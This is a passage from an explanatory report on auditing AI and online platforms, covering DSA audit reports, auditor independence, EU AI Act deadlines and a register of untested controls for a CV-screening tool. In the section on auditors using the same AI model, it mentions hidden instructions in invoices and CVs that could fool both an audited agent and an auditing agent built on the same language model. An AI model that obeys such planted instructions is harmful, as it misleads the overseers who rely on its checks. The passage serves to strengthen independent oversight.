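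Solarova and colleagues found that auditors admitted limitations alongside negative conclusions and made unsupported claims alongside positive ones. If this pattern is general, platforms have a reason to prefer auditors who disclose less. But the admissions came only from KPMG's audit of TikTok. KPMG may have been more cautious than EY, or TikTok may have kept worse records. The researchers also saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing accuracy figures. Still, readers of the public report cannot tell how many accounts EY used to test YouTube's age detection.

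KPMG's negative conclusion on TikTok is also hard to reconcile with the audit rules. Under those rules, an auditor should reach a negative conclusion only when confident that the platform failed, and should reach no conclusion when the evidence is insufficient. KPMG could reply that a platform that cannot document changes to its recommender system has failed to show compliance, but this does not show that the settings failed to work.

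Auditors who rely on what a platform tells them about its algorithm can repeat its mistakes. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations of why it recommends videos. For accounts that had never posted a comment, TikTok explained 34% of the videos with "You commented on similar videos".

One recommendation is that auditors simulate users and observe how the algorithm responds. For example, an auditor could create accounts for a 15-year-old and a 25-year-old, have both watch the same videos, and compare the advertisements they receive. If the 15-year-old's account starts to receive advertisements for running shoes after watching videos about marathons, the auditor has evidence of profiling that no policy document would reveal. Platforms change quickly, so auditors would have to repeat these tests during the year.

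### Yardsticks set by the platform

Holznagel reviewed most of the first-round audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and criticised how auditors chose their criteria. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as the criterion and added the company's own definition where there was one. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no place in the report where EY interpreted the DSA or called Meta's definition inadequate.

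The law contains many imprecise terms. For example, platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defines this as seven infringements in a year, after which the user loses access in the affected region for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts this definition can check whether Facebook applied it consistently, but not whether the law allows Facebook to leave a user unsuspended after six infringements.

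Holznagel gives another example from the duty to offer recommendations without profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's setting did not stay on, so users had to keep choosing it. EY did not mention this as a problem, and it had not worked out what the law required beyond the existence of an option.

An audit opinion based on the platform's interpretation of the law is much weaker evidence of legal compliance than one based on an independent interpretation, even if auditors are entitled to rely on the platform's. The auditors' defence is reasonable, since accountants have no special authority to interpret a new law and the audit rules tell them to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, so they may use the platform's measurements but not its interpretation of the law. The recital about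 "positive with comments" fits the auditors' practice better than he allows. Publishing the benchmarks at least lets outsiders object that seven infringements are too many.

Holznagel also found EY's testing limited. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook automatically confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. One test can be enough for an automatic step like this, but EY did not report which language, device or type of content it had tried, so a reader cannot judge whether the result applies to the rest of the service.

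### No assurance on the algorithms

In its report on YouTube, EY stated that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. EY explained that it had examined the algorithms only as far as needed for the specific duties. It added that algorithms may not work consistently or precisely and may reproduce their programmers' biases.

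Holznagel considers these good reasons to examine the algorithms more closely. EY had done some technical work, such as comparing the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system with the public description of its main parameters. Such a comparison can show that the description is accurate, but not that the system is safe for users or that an option to reduce certain videos has a noticeable effect.

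The second-round results on recommender systems need the same caution. KPMG counted no negative conclusions on these duties, compared with 13% to 25% a year earlier. The duties mainly require platforms to explain their systems and offer options. KPMG adds that many platforms still say too little about how they weight parameters, and that no platform had controls mature enough for an auditor to rely on them alone.

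### Why auditors skipped duties under investigation

EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. These included the duties to assess and reduce risks to society, such as threats to elections or public health. The auditors said they could not be sure their own evidence was sufficient, because the Commission was investigating the platforms over the same duties and might have evidence they had not seen.

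The European Contact Group, which represents large audit firms, recommends this approach. Albert believes the firms also fear being held liable if the Commission later contradicts them (*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

Declining to conclude is better than giving a positive opinion on weak evidence. But Holznagel notes that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. Also, under the audit rules, auditors with reasonable doubts should adapt their methods and run tests, and an investigation seems a good reason for doubt. Investigations and appeals can last for years, so declining to conclude while they continue could leave the most disputed duties without an independent opinion for most of that time.

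### Two auditors of X

X's first audit, by FTI Consulting, shows that auditors can assess duties that a regulator is already investigating. The Commission had opened proceedings over X's handling of risks to society, but FTI still examined X's duties in that area and reached negative conclusions on two of them. It found basic gaps in how X assessed the effects of its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data. X said that it had assessed data risks separately but did not provide that assessment.

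FTI also questioned X's policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X treated the policy purely as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts online might also increase risk. FTI therefore had to assess the policy itself rather than only check that a risk assessment existed. FTI was also more specific about its criteria elsewhere, such as when it applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions. Holznagel acknowledges that X may have complied less than other platforms, which would explain some of the negative conclusions.

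X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on these risks, partly because the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, which covers August 2024 to June 2025, gives no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation. Albert sees the change of auditor as a sign that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one.

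For another 14 duties, BDO checked only the design of X's processes because X had reported no relevant cases during the period. One was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A platform of X's size very likely has such users, so a lack of suspensions could mean that the control was not running. To test whether it was, an auditor could check which accounts appeared repeatedly among the posts X had removed as illegal.

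BDO called its overall opinion on X "negative", although it had not reached a negative conclusion on any duty. The audit rules require at least one negative conclusion for a negative overall opinion. BDO explained that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten provisions under investigation. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors faced the same problem in 2025 and issued no overall opinion. Anyone comparing only the overall results would think X had done worse than Facebook and Instagram.

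The ten provisions included the duty to keep a public archive of advertisements, and the auditor gave no opinion on whether X had met it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the archive lacked essential data and was difficult to access, faults that outsiders could see for themselves.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A platform selects and pays its own auditor, and the European Commission tries to limit the influence this gives the platform. The auditor should not also sell related services to the platform, such as advice on its controls, and the platform may not steer the auditor's methods or conclusions. Their contract has to appear as an annex to the audit report.

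However, the platform itself checks whether an auditor is independent enough to hire. Each audit also covers whether the platform followed the audit rules the year before. According to Albert, 17 of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports kept the same firm. Those firms therefore had to assess arrangements they had taken part in, and the rules require them to explain how they stayed objective.

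An auditor can follow every rule and still know that it may lose a client by writing a critical report. X's decision to replace FTI shows that nothing in the system prevented X from dropping a critical auditor. The decision does not prove that X was punishing FTI, since companies change auditors for many reasons and some EU audit laws require periodic changes.

Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded audit bodies as neglected alternatives. Rotation would stop a platform from keeping a lenient auditor indefinitely, but the platform could still choose a lenient successor. It would help more if the Commission chose the auditor and charged the platform for the work. A smaller change would be to require every new auditor to report what had happened since its predecessor's negative conclusions on each point. BDO would then have had to say whether X had fixed the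 gaps FTI found.

Independence also does not guarantee careful work. Albert reports that the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X or the DSA.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and degrees of independence

A vendor that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system has also paid an outside auditor. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers, which requires them to be impartial and forbids them to advise clients on the systems they certify. A buyer should therefore ask whether the certifier works to ISO/IEC 42006. That standard does not govern DSA audits, and it still allows the client to choose and pay the certifier.

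Ghanem and Al-Bander, who also grade evidence by who could falsify it, propose grading the auditor's independence instead of answering yes or no:

| Grade | Who carries out the audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | The people or the AI agent responsible for the work |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |

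Ghanem and Al-Bander put the AI Act's notified bodies at grade 3, but the provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, which matches their description of grade 2. DSA auditors would get grade 2 on the same scale.

They add that ISO/IEC 42006 covers impartiality but not whether the auditor and the client rely on the same AI model, which matters when auditors use AI themselves.

### When the auditor uses the same AI model

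In the earlier example of an AI agent that checks a company's invoices, suppose the internal auditors use a second agent to check the first one's work. If both agents run on the same language model, a hidden instruction that fools one will probably fool the other. The second agent's agreement is then little evidence that the first agent's work is correct, even if the audit team is honest and competent.

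Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled this effect mathematically. They estimated that such an audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults that the first agent had missed, counting just the types of fault that leave a trace in ordinary logs.

| Step | Invoices |
|---|---|
| The first agent misses 10% of the faults | 1,000 |
| For 90% of these, both agents miss the fault for the same reason | 900 |
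| The second agent has a chance of catching the rest | 100 |
| It catches almost all of them | 99 |
| The internal team reports 60% of what the agent catches | 59 |

The team would report 59 of the 1,000 missed faults, or 5.9%. If the second agent also missed 10% of faults, but independently of the first, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 and the team would report 540.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, rather than measured, the 10% miss rate, the 90% share of common failures and the 60% chance that an internal team reports what the agent finds. When they varied the share of common failures between 80% and 95% and the chance of reporting between 40% and 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. Their model also leaves out any faults that the human auditors find themselves. The 5.9% therefore illustrates how little a second agent adds if it shares most of the first agent's blind spots, and is not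 an estimate of how well internal audits work.

Two ways of improving the audit give different results in the model. An outside firm that used the same AI model as the audited agent and tamper-evident records would find and report 8.9% of the missed faults of the worst-detected type. An internal team that used different AI models, ordinary rule-based software and records from attested hardware would find and report 51.6%. The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that this mixture shares only 5% of its failures with the audited agent. Under a less favourable assumption it falls to 30.6%, still well above the outside firm's result. Hiring an outsider may therefore help less than expected if the outsider uses the same AI model.

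Using another company's model does not remove the problem completely. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges from seven model families, which together provided only about as much information as two independent judges. The number of independent opinions that *n* judges provide is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the judges' errors coincide, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). At ρ = 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that equivalent number above about 2.3. These judges evaluated AI-written text, so the correlation may differ for auditing tools.

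People can share blind spots too. For example, two recruiters may undervalue the same unusual career. But a recruiter does not share a language model's particular weaknesses, such as following instructions hidden in a CV. Simple software that compares the time of each decision with the time of each letter does not share them either, although it will repeat any error in the log it reads.

Audit firms may not notice the problem on their own. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's audit regulator reviewed the country's six largest firms and found that none formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that audit reports disclose the models used on both sides of the audit, and that nobody assume independence if a company withholds this information. They also propose that the opinion be signed by a named person who has the authority to refuse.

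An auditor might check an employer's CV-screening tool by having a language model reassess 2,000 rejected applications, and find that it also rejects 98% of them. If the tool and the auditor both use the same supplier's model, both systems may be undervaluing the same foreign degrees. The employer should ask which model and version the auditor used, and have experienced recruiters reassess a random 200 of the applications both systems rejected, without seeing either system's result.

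## Handling untested controls while the rules are phased in

An auditor can run an operating test only on a control that has already handled real cases. In December 2026, a year before the AI Act's main duties begin for the CV tool, some of the tool's controls have run for five months and others have been written down but not yet used. The vendor needs a way to record which controls are in use, because customers already want to know whether the tool complies.

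### The timetable after the July 2026 amendment

The dates below come from the amendment and from a timeline that the European Parliament updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, the duty to support staff's AI literacy, and bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, general-purpose models, governance and penalties |
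| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Generative systems released before August 2026 must mark their output as artificial |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a regulatory sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including recruitment tools |
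| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union postponed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, the requirements for the system itself, and the duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone the section containing the assessment procedures in Article 43, but these have nothing to apply to until the classification rule takes effect.

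According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendment did not suspend duties that already applied. If the vendor adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, the vendor must already make clear to applicants that they are talking to a machine. Discrimination and data protection law also apply to the CV tool today.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111 exempts many older systems from all of the Act except its bans. If a provider releases a high-risk system before the duties for its type begin, the rest of the Act applies only once the system's design changes significantly after that date. For the CV tool, the date is 2 December 2027.

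According to a recital, the first lawful sale counts for every later copy of the same type and model. If the vendor first sold version 2.6 to an employer in July 2026, it could sell the unchanged version to a hundred other employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment. The recital refers to "individual units", a term that suits physical products such as lifts better than online software that a vendor updates every month.

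Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as a substantial modification, while Article 111 refers to "significant changes in their designs". The difference probably matters little, because a recital in the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance. In the example, the vendor plans to release version 3.0 in January 2028 with a new language model to generate the scores. That is very likely a significant change, so version 3.0 will need a full assessment.

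The exemption gives vendors a reason to avoid changing old systems. If the vendor discovers in 2029 that version 2.6 undervalues older applicants, a thorough repair could bring the tool under the Act for the first time. An employer can reduce this problem by requiring the same evidence by contract, whether or not the Act applies.

Older systems intended for public authorities are exempt only until August 2030. If a city council uses version 2.6, both the vendor and the council must comply by then. A separate paragraph of Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, covers AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems.

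### Why the dates moved

The European Union explained in the amendment's recitals that standards, guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were all late. It added that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised companies' costs by more than lawmakers thought justified. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026)).

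Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the delay in setting up national authorities the more substantial cause. Standards are voluntary, so a provider can show compliance without them, but the Act cannot work in a country that has no body to enforce it.

Critics disagree about what lawmakers should have done. Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's problems lie in its design. A single standard for healthcare, policing and education may be of little use in any of them, and few notified bodies can assess products under several laws at once. Raposo writes that the amendment "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain", since a provider that lacked a standard in 2026 may still lack it in December 2027.

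European Digital Rights, Amnesty International, Access Now and other organisations opposed reopening the law at all. In a joint analysis summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, they call the postponement delayed accountability. They also object that lawmakers acted on weak evidence and without a proper impact assessment. They warn that companies may now treat the period before any new law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

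The delay disadvantages applicants. The employer in the example rejects 3,000 people a month, so it will reject about 48,000 in the 16 months between the old date and the new one. The delay also exempts more tools under Article 111. A CV tool first sold in January 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the old dates, but it is now exempt until its vendor changes the design significantly, which may never happen.

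Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how companies and authorities use the extra time. When Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) appeared in July, the drafts on bias and data quality had not yet reached public consultation. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once support such as these standards was available, with the present dates as the latest start. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start even if the standards are incomplete. A vendor that waits for the standards before building anything will have no operating evidence when the duties start.

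### Six states of a control

A vendor that uses the extra year well will have controls at very different stages. Six states are enough to describe them.

| State | Meaning | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not designed | The duty is on the list, but nobody has written a control for it | None |
| Designed | Someone has written down the owner, trigger, action, threshold and record | The specification |
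| Installed | The software or procedure is ready, but has not handled a real case | Settings and trials on a test copy |
| Running but untested | The control handles real cases, but nobody has completed an operating test | Raw logs and records |
| Tested and failed | An operating test found too many failures | A test report listing them |
| Tested and passed | The control met its threshold on real cases | A test report for a named version and period |

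The controls in the second, third and fourth rows are all "untested", but each needs different work. The vendor has to build the control in the second row, put the one in the third into use, and have someone examine the records of the one in the fourth. A manager who sees all three listed as "in progress" cannot tell whether a control needs a programmer or an auditor.

Labelling a control "implemented" can hide the fact that it doesn't work, which can be worse than having no control. The recruiters who spent four seconds on each rejection were carrying out an installed review, and the Spanish supervisor's spreadsheet would still give that review its top rating. An employer that believes the review works has no reason to check rejections in some other way, as it might if it knew it had no working review.

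If a company's managers mark failed controls in red and untested ones in yellow, a team can avoid red marks by testing nothing. For any claim about compliance, an untested control deserves no more credit than a failed one. The failed control is often closer to working, because its owner knows what to repair.

A control also returns to "running but untested", or even "installed", when the vendor replaces the language model, because a test of the old ranking doesn't support a claim about the new one.

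### How auditors report controls that they could not test

Auditors of outsourced services, such as payroll processing, have long reported on the design of controls separately from their operation. In a type 1 report under the international standard ISAE 3402, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. In a type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the tests and their results.

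A vendor can obtain a type 1 report soon after switching on its controls. The report is useful to an early customer, but it covers only the "installed" state. Many software companies hold American SOC 2 reports, which use the same two types. A buyer of the CV tool should ask which type of report the vendor has and which controls it covers, since a SOC 2 report on data security contains no evidence about recruiters.

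Even a type 2 report may contain controls that the auditor could not test. If the vendor has a procedure for serious incidents but none occurred, the auditor writes that the control **did not operate in the period**, and readers should count it as untested. As with the cases that X did not report to BDO, "no incidents" can also mean that nobody noticed them, so the auditor should look for events that ought to have triggered the control.

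A **scope limitation** means the auditor could not obtain evidence that should have been available. If the employer deleted the logs for January and February, for example, the auditor can limit the opinion to March through June, or qualify it, but cannot assume the missing months resembled the others. If the gap is large enough, the auditor has to disclaim an opinion.

Some reports leave out a subcontractor's controls by agreement, which auditors call a carve-out. A report on the CV tool might exclude the controls of the company that supplies its language model. The buyer then needs separate evidence about those controls, even if every control in the vendor's report passed.

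### Conditional approval in US defence contracting

Conditional approval lets an organisation go ahead with known gaps if it closes them by a fixed date. The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers how contractors protect sensitive information, has detailed rules for this.

At Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points, one for each security requirement. For each unmet requirement, the assessor subtracts five, three or one, depending on how much damage the gap could do (eCFR, *CMMC Scoring Methodology*). To get conditional status, the contractor needs at least 88 points, which is 0.8 times the number of requirements (the rule's section on correction plans, *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*). *CMMC Update*, a consultant's guide to the rule, gives the same figure (Snodgrass, 2025).

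Even with a high score, contractors may not defer requirements worth more than one point, with an exception for encryption. Some one-point requirements are also too basic to defer.

| Contractor | Requirements not met | Score | Conditional status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 worth one point each | 90 | Yes, if all 20 are eligible for deferral |
| B | 23 worth one point each | 87 | No, because the score is below 88 |
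| C | One worth five points | 105 | No, because the missing requirement is too important |

The contractor must close all the gaps within 180 days, or its conditional status expires. The Federal Register (2025) confirms this limit for Levels 2 and 3. Level 1 has no conditional status.

These rules prevent a company from offsetting one serious gap with many minor successes, or from renewing a temporary approval indefinitely. CMMC is less useful as a model for recording the state of each control. Assessors can record only three findings: met, not met and not applicable. "Not applicable" counts as "met", and so does a temporary deficiency if the contractor has a suitable plan and shows progress in correcting it. A contractor with a perfect score of 110 may therefore still have known faults that the score does not show.

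The scheme was also supposed to start in four phases over three years (Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024)). The second phase would have required many contractors to get independent assessments from 10 November 2026 (Alspach's *CMMC* (2026)). In July the department suspended that phase, fearing that the cost would drive companies out of defence work (SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026)).

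By September the Defense Department had received more than 1,100 responses about reform, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In October a task force outlined its first steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The United States postponed outside assessments, but the security requirements still apply and contractors continue to assess themselves. The EU, by contrast, postponed the obligations themselves. Contractors that must keep their controls running at least accumulate records that an assessor can examine later, but they may still overrate themselves. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys in which contractors' confidence had grown while their ability to prove compliance lagged.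 Both surveys came from companies that sell compliance products or services.

### Drills for controls that rarely run

The CV tool's stop function may never be used for a real problem, so the vendor and the employer need drills. The quarterly halt of a test copy shows only that the software stops. A fuller drill also tests the people who have to notice the problem and decide to act.

For example, without warning the team on duty, a manager could introduce a fault that makes the test copy give every applicant a score of zero. The manager then records when someone notices, when the tool stops and whether any letters leave the queue in between. If the button works within ten seconds but nobody notices the fault for two days, the real tool with the same fault would have misjudged about 220 applications by then.

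Drills are a poor way to estimate how often a control fails. By the formula for clean samples, four successful drills are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%, and twelve with a rate as high as 22%. Drills are more useful for finding specific faults, such as an emergency contact who left the company in March.

A drill is not a real case, so a stop function that has only passed a drill stays "installed" in the register. The entry can add "no real event in the period; drill passed on 14 October 2026".

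### Compensating controls and parallel running

A compensating control limits the same harm while the main control is missing. Suppose the main control is to hide the tool's score until recruiters have made a provisional decision, but the software cannot do this yet. Until it can, a second recruiter who cannot see the score could re-read a random 10% of proposed rejections before the letters go out. With 3,000 proposed rejections a month, the second recruiter would re-read 300, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each.

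The second recruiter would probably find out within a month or two whether the score was misleading colleagues. But the re-reading would correct mistakes only in the 10% it covers, so the employer would have to expand it if the results were bad. The stopgap also needs its own entry in the register, a test and an end date. Under the CMMC rules, an alternative measure counts as equivalent only if the defence department's chief information officer has judged it equally effective and the contractor's environment has not changed since. The employer could likewise have someone outside the recruitment team approve its substitute measures.

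Running a new version in parallel with the old one produces evidence about it before anyone relies on it. For three months, version 3.0 could score every application in the background while recruiters keep using version 2.6. From about 10,000 applications, the vendor could check whether version 3.0 logs every case, how its results differ between groups, and on which applicants the two versions disagree. Experienced recruiters could then re-read a sample of those applicants' applications without seeing either score.

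Nobody acts on the background scores, so parallel running does not show whether recruiters would catch version 3.0's mistakes. It also uses real applicants' data, so the employer needs a legal basis for using that data. After December 2027, parallel running may count as real-world testing under the AI Act.

### Regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision, usually before release. Under Article 57 of the Act, the company and the authority agree on a plan. At the end the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence in its conformity assessment. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act, but remains liable for any harm it causes.

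Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer for such close attention when they get little more than guidance in return. Raposo is also concerned that data protection authorities lack a clear role in the new EU-level sandbox that the AI Office may set up. The EU's final text seems to address part of this concern. It requires authorities that run a sandbox to involve data protection authorities when a system processes personal data, and it extends that rule to the AI Office where relevant.

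Timing may be a bigger obstacle for the CV vendor. Member states have until August 2027 to open a sandbox, a year later than the previous deadline. If a country waits until then, the vendor would have only four months in the sandbox before its duties start. Article 58 provides for common rules on how companies apply, take part and leave. Article 59 permits some reuse of personal data in sandboxes, but only for public-interest projects in areas such as health or transport safety, so a commercial CV tool would probably not qualify.

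Article 60 permits tests on real cases outside a sandbox, and the provider may run them with a future customer. The market surveillance authority must approve the test plan, and the people involved must normally give informed consent. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. The 2026 amendment extended Article 60 to AI in most regulated products, and a new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for others, such as machinery.

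Such a trial would give limited evidence about version 3.0 in daily use, because applicants who refuse consent may differ from those who agree, and recruiters who know they are in a trial may take more care. Until December 2027, the vendor can avoid the consent problem by studying the tool in ordinary use, as long as it complies with data protection and discrimination law.

### A register of 40 controls

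In the example, the vendor and the employer keep a joint register because neither has all the evidence. The register lists 40 controls that version 2.6 would need if the Act already applied to it. The figures are invented and are as of 5 December 2026.

| Duty | Not designed | Designed | Installed | Running but untested | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
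| Data governance | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Technical documentation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Record-keeping | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Instructions for deployers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Human oversight | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | **4** | **9** | **8** | **10** | **3** | **6** | **40** |

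Each control has an entry that lists its owner, the version tested, the evidence and a date for the next step. One entry from each state could look like this.

| Control | State | Evidence so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check accuracy on CVs written in a second language | Not designed | None | Data lead writes the control by 31 January 2027 |
| Hide the score until the recruiter has made a provisional decision | Designed | Specification of 12 October | Build by 31 March. A second recruiter re-reads 10% of rejections until then |
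| Stop the tool in an emergency | Installed | No real event. Drill passed on 14 October | Unannounced drill in January |
| Record a recruiter's decision before each rejection letter | Running but untested | About 15,000 decisions since July | Compare every letter with the log in February |
| Compare the test CVs with the applicant pool before each round of testing | Failed | Reports for only two of four rounds | Find the cause, then retest after the next two rounds |
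| Block a release if accuracy is below 88% | Passed | An auditor repeated the tests for all three releases since February | Retest for version 3.0 |

The same register could produce very different summary figures. The vendor has at least a design for 36 of the 40 controls, or 90%. A salesperson could truthfully quote that figure, but most customers would misunderstand it. The vendor has installed 27 controls, or 68%, counting those that failed, and only six, or 15%, have passed an operating test.

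Six of the nine tested controls passed, but the untested controls would not necessarily pass at the same rate, because companies tend to start with the controls that are easiest to test. Five of the six passes concern documentation and accuracy, where an auditor can compare files or repeat a calculation. None of the eight human oversight controls has passed.

The strongest statement that the register supports is roughly this:

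> On 5 December 2026, version 2.6 needed 40 controls. Six had passed an operating test for the versions and periods shown in the register, but none of the six was a human oversight control. Three had failed an operating test, and 31 had not had one. Of those 31, ten were running, eight were installed, nine existed only as designs and four had no design.

The vendor can add its plans and target dates, as long as it keeps them separate from the results. It can't describe the tool as "compliant" or "85% of the way to compliance", because the controls differ in importance and one missing control can be enough to breach the Act.

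The vendor and the employer must have a control running by about 1 May 2027 to collect six months of operating records and leave a month for testing before 2 December 2027. That leaves less than five months to build the nine controls that exist only as designs. The results for version 2.6 will carry over to version 3.0 only for controls that the new language model doesn't affect, such as the lock that holds back letters.

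### When an untested control should block release

The vendor cannot lawfully release version 3.0 in January 2028 if that version fails even one of the Act's requirements. A provider that assesses itself must declare that its system complies, and the Act offers it no equivalent of CMMC's conditional status, so a correction plan cannot replace a missing control. CMMC assessors likewise score a missing requirement as "not met" even if the contractor has a plan for it.

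The vendor should design and install every required control before release. It can postpone an operating test only if the test needs real use of the new version. Even then, an untested control should block release if the vendor has skipped a check that was possible earlier, or if a failure would cause serious harm before anyone could detect and correct it.

| Control | Check possible before release | Decision if the vendor has not done it |
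|---|---|---|
| Hold back letters without a recruiter's decision | Attempt to send one from a test copy | Block |
| Log every application | Compare the log with receipts during parallel running | Block, because later tests depend on the log |
| Stop the tool in an emergency | Drill | Block |
| Catch wrongly rejected applicants | Planted errors in a training queue | Block, because these applicants rarely learn of the mistake |
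| Compare rejection rates every month | Trial calculation on the results of parallel running | Block until the trial is done, then release with a fixed date for the first real comparison |

A staged release avoids most of the circularity that a vendor might object to in this rule. The tool needs tested controls before release, but a control needs real use to pass an operating test. The vendor could first supply version 3.0 to one employer, with a second recruiter re-reading every proposed rejection before the letter goes out. After a month, it would have about 3,000 decisions to test. If the controls pass, it could then reduce the re-reading and add customers.

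The first stage should end automatically. The vendor could program version 3.0 to stop proposing rejections after 180 days unless someone outside the sales team has recorded a passed test in the register. Without this limit, the employer may drop the second recruiter to save money, and the untested control will stay in use.

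## Monitoring, changes and inspections after release

The vendor's declaration of conformity has no expiry date, but it can stop matching the tool that customers use. This happened when the employer moved from version 3.2 to version 3.4, which was less accurate. A finding of conformity can also go out of date even if the software stays the same, because the applicants change.

### When a change requires a new assessment

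A substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects a system's compliance or intended purpose, requires a new assessment. Under the European Commission's text of Article 43(4), this applies even if only the current customer keeps using the system.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* treats an AI system as new after any change that "may affect" its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A vendor should therefore not wait for proof that a change affected compliance before treating the system as new.

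Article 43(4) exempts systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical file. The recital describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so a provider that retrains its tool by hand would have to rely on the definition instead and show that it had planned the change.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A plan that reads "we may improve the model from time to time" would cover almost any change without requiring any tests. A useful plan states what will change, which tests the new version must pass and what happens if it fails.

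### Three changes to the CV tool

Suppose the vendor plans to retrain the ranking every three months on the latest year of applications. Its file requires each retrained model to be at least 88% accurate and to reject no more than 35% of strong applicants of either sex. The first retrained model is 91% accurate and rejects 31% of strong women, so it needs no new assessment. The second is also 91% accurate but rejects 44% of strong women, so the vendor must discard it or assess the tool again.

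A new upstream language model is harder to plan for. CERRE's answer depends on whether the original assessment anticipated the update, but the vendor could not have tested a model that did not exist yet. At most, the vendor could have specified the tests a successor must pass. That might be enough for a small update from the same supplier. A new generation can change every score, so the vendor should normally treat it as a substantial modification. The same applies if the supplier replaces the model without telling the vendor, because the definition does not depend on who made the change.

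In the new assessment, a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect, according to the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which CERRE cites.

The third change is a new use, in which the employer feeds performance reviews and attendance data into the tool to rank its own staff for promotion. CERRE considers a similar case, with video analysis added, likely to be a substantial modification. Annex III lists recruitment and promotion as distinct uses, and CERRE assumes that a move from one listed use to another is substantial.

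If the employer makes this change itself, it becomes the provider of the modified system. It must then write a technical file and sign a declaration for a tool that another company built. The vendor must provide information and access, but asking the vendor to assess the new use would usually be easier.

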